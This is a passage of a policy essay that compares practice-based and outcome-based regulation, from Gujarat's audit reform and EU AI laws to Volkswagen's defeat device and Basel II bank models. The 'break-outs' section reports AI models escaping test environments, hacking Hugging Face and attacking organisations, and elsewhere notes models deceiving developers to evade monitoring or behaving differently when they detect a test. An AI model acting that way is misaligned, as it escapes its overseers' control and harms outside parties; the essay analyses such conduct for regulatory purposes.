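Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then remeasured a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000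 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the same colleges to plants under the usual system, which let them compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
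| Share of readings, for all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers just below the limit because these were legal without looking suspiciously low. They did so even for some plants far cleaner than the law required, probably because inventing a reading cost less than taking one.

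The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and not by attracting more honest people. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reason to think those high readings were genuine, since the plants had a history of violations.

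The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in fewer than 10 per cent of its responses to plants polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent of its responses to plants at more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly above the limit could expect little more than a letter or a citation, so more truthful audits gave them little reason to clean up.

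Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But it can't have been the whole explanation, because the researchers estimate that an auditor who skipped the fieldwork saved about 26,000 rupees per plant, while falling from the top pay band to the bottom cost only 17,500. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

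The researchers estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They followed the system for only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have found ways to collude with the people checking them.

### Checking the plant instead of the paperwork

Gujarat's usual system had most of the safeguards a legislature might think of, including auditor qualifications, workload limits, rotation of auditors and the threat of disqualification. These failed because nobody regularly went back to the smokestack to check the auditor's readings. Re-measuring one reading in five and no longer letting plants choose their auditors achieved what those rules had not. A law that only requires more qualifications for auditors or longer plans is therefore unlikely to fix paper compliance.

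This remedy works best where two teams can measure the same thing. A second team can sample a factory's waste water, or repeat an AI developer's test for dangerous abilities if it has access to the same model. A safety case is harder to check because it contains judgements as well as measurements. The nearest equivalent would be a team that tries to show the platform is unsafe, and that the operator neither chose nor paid. Such a team would also counter the confirmation bias that worries Leveson.

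Honest findings change a firm's conduct only if they have consequences. Gujarat's board had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so the worst polluters knew that a truthful report could get them shut down. In the American states, the prospect of saving money may have had the same effect. Responsible Care had neither explicit penalties nor, apparently, large enough savings to keep its members improving. For hazards that are expensive to fix and unlikely to harm the firm itself, a government has to attach consequences to the findings of the plan or audit.

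Such consequences can also make firms less willing to look for problems, as Coglianese and Lazer warned. In Gujarat, about 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, sometimes because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the usual system were among those that didn't file. The board therefore has to penalise plants for filing no report as well as for filing a bad one. Gujarat's rules already allowed it to close a plant that failed to submit an audit.

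## What practices do AI laws now require, and do developers follow them?

Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants auditors had to measure. The new AI laws also require practices, but they mostly let each developer decide what to test for and what to do about the results. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do so.

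CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds that all of them call for the same core practices, which are a safety framework, some publication of it, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. Much of this was already normal practice. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks. The law mainly added a penalty for developers that break their frameworks.

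### Duties and dates

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Send to the EU's AI Office and follow (code) |
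| Report on each new model | Publish | Publish | Publish | Send to the AI Office (code) |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) |
| Outside checks | Disclose any | Disclose any | Yearly audit | Outside testers, with exceptions (code) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales |

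All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

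New York copied most of this wording but gave the government a larger role. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the schedule for reports on internal use. Large developers must register with the office and pay its running costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also write detailed rules.

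From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with any redactions. Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside assessments but, according to CSIS, removed the requirement before the bills were final.

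The European Act itself gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models four broad duties: to test the models, assess and mitigate their "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and others must show this some other way. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

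The penalties differ even more than the duties. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could owe the EU up to $600 million, while a $1 million fine in California would be 0.005% of its yearly sales.

### Could a firm publish a weak framework and comply?

All three state laws let developers choose their own tests, capability thresholds and safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

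A developer could write a framework that says this about biological weapons: "One employee will ask each new model ten questions about pathogens. If that employee finds the answers alarming, the chief executive will consider what to do." It could then add a few sentences on each of the other nine subjects. California's attorney general could argue that this document isn't a framework, because the statute defines one as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That argument might succeed against a document this thin, but it would be much weaker against 30 competent-looking pages that set the capability thresholds too high for any model to reach.

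The objection is largely right about California. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer with a weak framework takes a legal risk if it advertises a strong one. But the ban doesn't cover statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and it doesn't require developers to improve their frameworks.

New York requires a developer to describe its methods "in detail", which SB 53 does not, and the state's new office could make rules specifying how much detail is enough. The Illinois audit is of limited help because the auditor compares the developer's conduct with the statute and the developer's own plan, so a developer that promised to ask ten questions and did so would pass. The objection is weakest against the EU, where developers must assess and mitigate risks regardless of what they have written. The code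 lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can still decide that those criteria fall short of what the Act requires.

State laws also create an incentive to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to publishing ratings for four kinds of risk with every model, and another's commits it to two. Each releases three models and forgets to publish the ratings, so the first misses twelve and the second six. If a court counted each missing rating as a separate violation, the first developer would face a maximum penalty of $12 million and the second $6 million, though SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. Neither sum would trouble a large company, but its lawyers will still notice that each specific promise adds a possible ground for a lawsuit.

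The better argument for these laws is that leading developers had already made fairly demanding promises to reassure customers, employees and governments, and withdrawing them would be embarrassing. SB 53 gave outsiders a legal standard to hold developers to, and outsiders started using it within weeks.

### Disputes over OpenAI's promises

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity ability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The company's safety framework at the time, the Preparedness Framework, required special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Fortune,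 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards applied in narrower circumstances, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

A developer that writes its own rules can therefore write them loosely, by accident or on purpose, and then argue for the reading that suits it. Nobody negotiates a safety framework with its developer, so a court interpreting an unclear one would lack what it usually has in a contract dispute, which is another party who negotiated the wording and can say what it was supposed to mean.

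The next dispute was over a more plainly worded commitment. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which an AI system slips out of human oversight. It also promised to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety documents for these releases gave no tiers for any of the four risks.

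OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had tested the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk, so it was not hiding a dangerous ability. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Judging by the published documents, the Midas Project has the stronger case. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it left the results out of its summary, and if it never assigned them, it didn't follow its framework. OpenAI could argue that its other tests were equivalent, which is more plausible for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Only the attorney general can bring the case, so the Midas Project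 can't take its complaint to court.

### Rewriting the framework

Companies can also revise their commitments before they break them. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that pausing would not make anyone safer if its competitors carried on.

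SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its change. The law allows such changes if the developer publishes and justifies them within 30 days. The developer doesn't have to ask permission or give advance notice, so it could weaken a safeguard and release a model weeks before telling the public about the change.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers loosen their frameworks, because a test that seemed important in 2024 may turn out to measure nothing useful, and companies would make very few promises if they could never withdraw them. A law could answer Anthropic's argument about competition by making every developer pause under the same conditions. A law that enforces only each company's own promises doesn't solve the competition problem, because a company that expects to fall behind can withdraw its promise.

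### The summer's break-outs

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Lawmakers had written incident-reporting rules partly to address AI systems that evade human control, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

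The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident". A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack by a model only if the harm reaches the law's catastrophic level of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It has to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its monitoring only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A model that breaks into another company's computers and steals data could easily fall outside all of these categories.

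New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. A draft federal bill would remove the requirement that an incident cause actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In August OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

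California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit also calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms the community at large. A state can bring it without any AI statute, so general law still applies where a list of required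 practices leaves a gap.

The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, so any investigations would be an early test of them.

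They would also test how far the Act reaches. It exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers dispute this. If those lawyers are right, the American and European laws both leave out these incidents, but for different reasons. SB 53 covers the internal use of a model but requires a report only after severe harm. The European rules recognise a wider range of harms but may not apply until the developer has finished experimenting.

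### Flexible duties or specific rules?

Coglianese and Crum offer the fullest defence of this flexible approach. They consider AI too varied and changeable for fixed rules, and favour management-based regulation, with firms continuing to monitor their systems after release. They compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore but allows its owner to pull it back, whereas a guardrail keeps cars on one fixed road. A leash protects people only if someone holds it firmly, so firms have to supervise their AI systems and regulators have to supervise the firms.

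*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from similar premises: the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. A broad principle, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, suits these conditions because it doesn't go out of date. A specific rule, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities using a set protocol, is easier to enforce and makes clear exactly what a company must do, but it encourages box-ticking and soon becomes outdated. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The law should probably become more specific as everyone learns which practices work.

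Coglianese and Crum would have started roughly where California did, and so would Schuett and colleagues, but they disagree about what should come next. Coglianese and Crum see flexibility as a lasting need because the technology keeps changing, while Schuett and colleagues see it mostly as a response to a lack of knowledge, which can shrink. The choice depends on whether knowledge about good safety practice accumulates faster than new models make it obsolete.

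The first year of SB 53 provides some evidence for each side. OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguards and missing risk tiers resulted from letting companies draft their own obligations. A rule making every developer report on the same list of risks in the same format would have prevented the argument over the tiers, without requiring a deep understanding of how AI works. This supports the position of Schuett and colleagues.

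The most specific parts of SB 53, however, have held up worst. Legislators defined a reportable incident in September 2025, but the following July a kind of incident they had worried about fell outside the definition. The threshold of 10^26 operations has also excluded capable models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below it. A general duty to report any serious loss of control would probably have covered the break-outs, though developers would then have argued over what counts as "serious".

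Those definitions caused trouble partly because nobody could change them quickly. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to review the definition of an incident, and the legislature would have to act on any recommendation. Ziosi (2026) observes in *Trust but Verify* that how California handles such choices will matter well beyond the state. New York's office is in a better position because it can make rules itself. A bill published by the New York State Senate would go further and have the office review its regulations every year, updating them for new science, new models and past incidents. That is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, and it would allow a specific rule that fails to be corrected without waiting years.

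California has also adopted the flexibility of both proposals but little of the supervision. SB 53 doesn't require any official to approve a framework, inspect a developer or repeat its tests. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives neither of them a routine way to check whether a developer's account is true. Coglianese and Crum would presumably consider this too little oversight.

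### What can outsiders check?

Once a Californian developer has published its framework, anyone can compare its promises with the reports that accompany each model. The Midas Project spotted the missing tiers using only these documents. But comparing them reveals only omissions. If OpenAI had printed "Tier 1" beside all four risks, readers could not have told whether the ratings came from careful testing or a quick guess.

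Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unless a developer discloses how much computing power it used to train a model, outsiders can only estimate the amount, so they may not be able to tell whether the law covers that model.

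Incident reports are confidential in all three states. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027 and New York from 2028, so the public will learn roughly how many incidents developers reported, but not which companies reported late or not at all. Officials who receive a report will also find lateness hard to prove, because the evidence of when a deadline started is in the company's internal emails and logs. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the 72-hour deadline starts when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred.

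Employees are the most likely source of that evidence. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger, and require large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for them. The new protection in California's SB 53 covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a skipped test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. CSIS notes that New York's act is one of the few schemes it compared that does not protect whistleblowers.

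An Illinois auditor will see much more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate first passed it, gave auditors access to unredacted documents and anything else they reasonably needed, though a developer could forbid them to copy or remove material. It barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and banned payments that depended on the findings. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's usual system. Illinois officials, like the public, receive a redacted report, so they may have to trust the auditor about whatever the developer has blacked out.

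The public sees least under the European system, because developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and have to publish at most a summary. The Commission can see more than any American state, because it can demand documents and evaluate a model directly. It could repeat a developer's test for dangerous abilities and compare the results. None of the state laws gives an official that power. But repeating a test won't show what happened during an experiment months earlier, and for the July break-outs the Commission is relying on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

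## What happened where laws set a result to be measured?

An outcome rule avoids disputes over what a firm's plan promised, because the regulator looks only at the result. But someone has to measure that result, and the firm gains if the figure looks good. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed an accurate test and predicted that people would neglect whatever it didn't measure. Governments that set limits for car emissions, air pollution and bank lending had a more basic problem, because the figures were often wrong.

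### Cars that saved fuel in the laboratory

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on carbon dioxide from new cars, which it enforced from 2012 and tightened until 2015. The limit applied to the average emissions of all the cars a manufacturer sold, and each manufacturer could choose how to meet it. No manufacturer met the limit at the start. If they had changed nothing, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began taxing cars based on their official emissions between 2008 and 2010.

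The official figure came from a laboratory test. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill, and the laboratory calculated its fuel consumption from the exhaust. Manufacturers paid the laboratories, and the rules let them remove optional equipment to save weight, take off the side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and overinflate the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the speeds in the test.

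Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel consumption figures with what drivers used on the road. They obtained records from a Dutch fuel-card company whose customers typed in their mileage each time they filled up. They calculated real consumption by dividing the litres bought by the distance driven since the last fill-up. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers.

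Official fuel consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for models released in 2006 to less than 4 litres for those released in 2014. On the road, consumption fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Road consumption exceeded the laboratory figure by about 12 per cent for the oldest cars and almost 55 per cent for the newest, so a 2014 car rated at 4 litres would typically burn about 6.2. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65 per cent of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

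Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people, but this could explain the growing gap only if their driving got steadily worse. If people drove more carelessly once they owned an efficient car, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which use about 30 per cent less energy than petrol cars, but it did not. The study's main weakness is that it had no unaffected group for comparison, because the policy covered every manufacturer. Still, the gap widened at all ten brands with the most data, just as the official figure began to affect fines and taxes.

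Car buyers probably gained from the gaming. Honest compliance would have pushed them towards cars they liked less, while gaming saved manufacturers money and kept prices down. Some buyers chose the wrong car because they believed the official figure, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations that loss was only about a tenth of the gain from lower prices. However, if a ton of carbon does $40 of damage, the emissions reductions that were reported but never happened would have prevented $1.2 billion of climate damage a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

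A regulator therefore can't rely on customers to expose this kind of gaming, and honest competitors face pressure to join in. In the simulations, regulation roughly tripled what a firm could gain by gaming the test when its rivals complied honestly. The EU began replacing the test with a more demanding one in 2017, and new cars must now record their fuel consumption on the road.

### Software that recognised the test

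The European rules did not explicitly forbid manufacturers from modifying test cars, but Volkswagen broke the law. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only during official tests. The limits were on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, not on carbon dioxide.

The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In the emissions test, a car on a treadmill follows a published pattern of speeds while nobody turns the wheel, which hardly ever happens in traffic. When the readings matched the test, the car ran cleanly. Otherwise the software weakened the emissions controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million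 cars worldwide had the software.

The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a similar case that American regulators had faced earlier. Truck-engine makers' products passed a laboratory test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. After some time on the road, the engines' computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the trucks more responsive and increased emissions as a result.

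Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by attaching portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Having a second team repeat the measurement, which worked well on Gujarat's auditors, would not have caught Volkswagen, because every honest laboratory that ran the official test would have obtained the same clean result. A regulator faces the same difficulty with an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

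### Clean air one day in six

The US Clean Air Act limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air. In the 2000s, a county's three-year average had to stay below 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county exceeds the limit, its state must write a plan to clean up the air, its factories face stricter permits, and it can lose federal money for roads.

Most monitors collected particles on a filter, which a technician had to remove and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA let many sites take a sample only one day in six. That cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling, according to EPA figures from 1993. The agency published the whole year's sampling dates in advance.

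Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to see what happened on the other five days. The satellite passed over the United States at about 10:30 every morning and measured how much particles in the air dimmed the sunlight. Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

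Few natural causes follow a six-day cycle, and Zou tested the explanation in several other ways. The cycle did not appear around sites that sampled every day. It disappeared where a monitor that sampled every sixth day had closed, because pollution rose on the days the monitor used to sample. It was also absent around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

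The gap was much larger than average in counties close to breaking the law. It was over 7 per cent when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms, while counties far below the limit had no gap. For example, a county with 16 micrograms on five days and 14.95 on the sixth, when the level is measured, would have a gap of 7 per cent. If this pattern continued, the official average would be 14.95, within the limit, while residents breathed an average of 15.8.

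Local governments seem to have played some part in this. They had up-to-date readings, which most factories lacked, and the county as a whole faced the penalty. When they expect dirty air, many issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain much of the gap. Counties with many wood-products factories, which often run below capacity and can shift their output between days, were also more likely to have large gaps.

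The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the comparison with data from 2014 to 2020, and its results only partly match Zou's. Pollution near sites that sampled one day in three was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days, where Zou had found almost no gap. The result for sites that sampled one day in six was inconclusive. Near daily monitors, pollution was about 4 per cent higher when the monitor was off.

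The last finding needs a different explanation, because a daily monitor is scheduled to run every day. It stops only when it breaks down or when the local agency services it, and an agency that expected high pollution could schedule maintenance for that day. The inspectors found no case of an agency doing so on purpose. But they noted that an agency generally has to report only 75 per cent of its scheduled samples, and that the EPA examines very few of them. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA selected about 20 data points, while the inspectors estimate that the agency would submit some 446,000 over the three years in question for fine particles alone.

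The evaluation also describes how, in 2017, Texas officials gave a company near-live readings from a local air monitor. According to a press report, the company used the readings to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after hearing the allegation.

Some dispute that polluters respond to the calendar. Industry representatives told the EPA that rearranging production around it would not be worth the money, and the agency said that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the inspectors' findings. The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024, but as long as the cycle stays fixed, anyone who knows one sampling date can work out the rest. Choosing the days at random would be a better remedy. The EPA had already rejected that because technicians visit each site in person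 and irregular visits cost more.

### Banks that rated their own loans

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses if borrowers don't repay. Under the older international rules, a bank needed the same capital for almost any company loan, so it could make riskier loans at higher interest without holding more capital. The Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

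The formula produces a "risk weight", and the basic requirement is that the bank hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the loan multiplied by that weight. For a loan of €1 million with a weight of 100 per cent, the bank needs €80,000 of capital. If its estimates bring the weight down to 49 per cent, it needs only €39,200. Supervisors had to approve the statistical models behind the estimates, and banks had to check them every year against actual defaults.

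Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the banks' estimates with what happened to the loans, using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same 45 banks had some loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own estimates and others whose requirements did not.

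| | Estimates set the capital | Estimates did not yet set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate saved them capital. If they had used the actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76 per cent more than they held.

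The two groups of loans went to different companies, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, where only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. The bank whose estimate counted put that chance 22 to 29 per cent lower than the other bank did.

The financial crisis does not explain the underestimates either. It raised defaults in 2008 and 2009, but the underestimates continued through the recovery, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans. Banks that were short of capital had the greatest incentive to underestimate risk, and they reported a lower risk for the same company in the same year than banks with plenty. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests that they knew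 they were understating the risk.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them, and the worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so a supervisor would have struggled to show that any particular choice was wrong. That difficulty supports Glaeser and Shleifer's case for cruder rules that are easier to enforce. A later agreement, Basel III, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital by using its own models.

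An AI developer that tests its own models against a legal limit would have the same incentive as these banks. Outsiders would find it harder to catch inaccurate estimates, because catastrophes, unlike defaults, are too rare to check them against.

### Houses that took years to rot

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a code that stated what a building must achieve and left the methods to the builder. For example, a house had to keep out moisture, but the builder could use any design that did so. The code came into force on 1 January 1993 and was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency, according to Layton in *Regulating the Building Industry*.

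Builders adopted a Mediterranean style with flat roofs, small eaves and a smooth outer skin, often with no drainage gap behind it. A 1995 change to the timber standard also let them frame houses in untreated pine. In earlier designs, eaves had kept rain off the walls, the gap had drained any water that got in, and treated timber had resisted rot if the wall stayed wet. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, point out that people dropped these protections separately and for different reasons, relying on expectations more than evidence. Regulators were then slow to react to signs that the new designs were failing.

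Estimates of the number of affected homes range from 22,000 to 89,000. PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion for about 42,000 buildings, while others have estimated up to NZ$23 billion. Many builders and architects had traded through companies that no longer existed by the time the damage appeared, so most of the liability fell on the local councils that had approved the houses. The national government eventually paid part of the repair bill for owners who gave up their claims against it or their council.

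Some of the damage took much longer to appear. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, describes 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, where serious defects were found in 2024. The law bars claims more than ten years after the faulty work, so the owners could not sue. One unit had sold for NZ$850,000, and the next sale was at about half that price. Mosley concludes that the complex lost NZ$26.2 million in value, but that figure applies the price drop between those two sales to all 61 units. The ten-year limit gives builders little reason to build walls that last longer than that.

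The leaks also had other causes. The government had ended an apprenticeship scheme for builders, and councils and private inspectors had approved houses on the basis of poor drawings and incomplete inspections. Layton questions whether the reform did more harm than good. As Zuccollo and Hensen report, Layton put the net cost of the leaks at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values, and calculated that a productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year from the freer rules would have covered it. That is a fair objection to judging the code by its worst result, but it doesn't show that builders achieved such a gain.

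This rule failed because nobody could measure the result when it mattered, so failure did not depend on anyone falsifying a measurement. An inspector can easily see whether a new wall has a drainage gap, but can't tell whether its frame will be dry in ten years. Builders told an official inquiry that proper drainage and waterproof joints would have added little to the cost of a house. When a result appears long after the decision that causes it, a practice rule may be the only one an inspector can enforce in time. New Zealand moved in that direction in 2004, with a system that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as still performance-based but more conservative.

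### A cap on sulphur

The United States had much more success with an outcome rule for sulphur dioxide. Coal-burning power plants release this gas, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that people breathe in. In 1990 Congress set a cap on the plants' total emissions that would eventually fall to 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 emissions. The cap applied to 110 of the dirtiest plants from 1995 and to nearly all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000.

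The government issued permits for one ton each, mostly for free. At the end of each year, a plant had to hand in a permit for every ton it had emitted. It could buy permits from other plants, sell any it didn't need or save them for later. Suppose one plant can remove sulphur for $100 a ton and another for $400. If each cuts 10,000 tons, the total cost is $5 million. If the first plant instead cuts 20,000 tons and sells its spare permits to the second, total emissions are the same but the total cost is $2 million.

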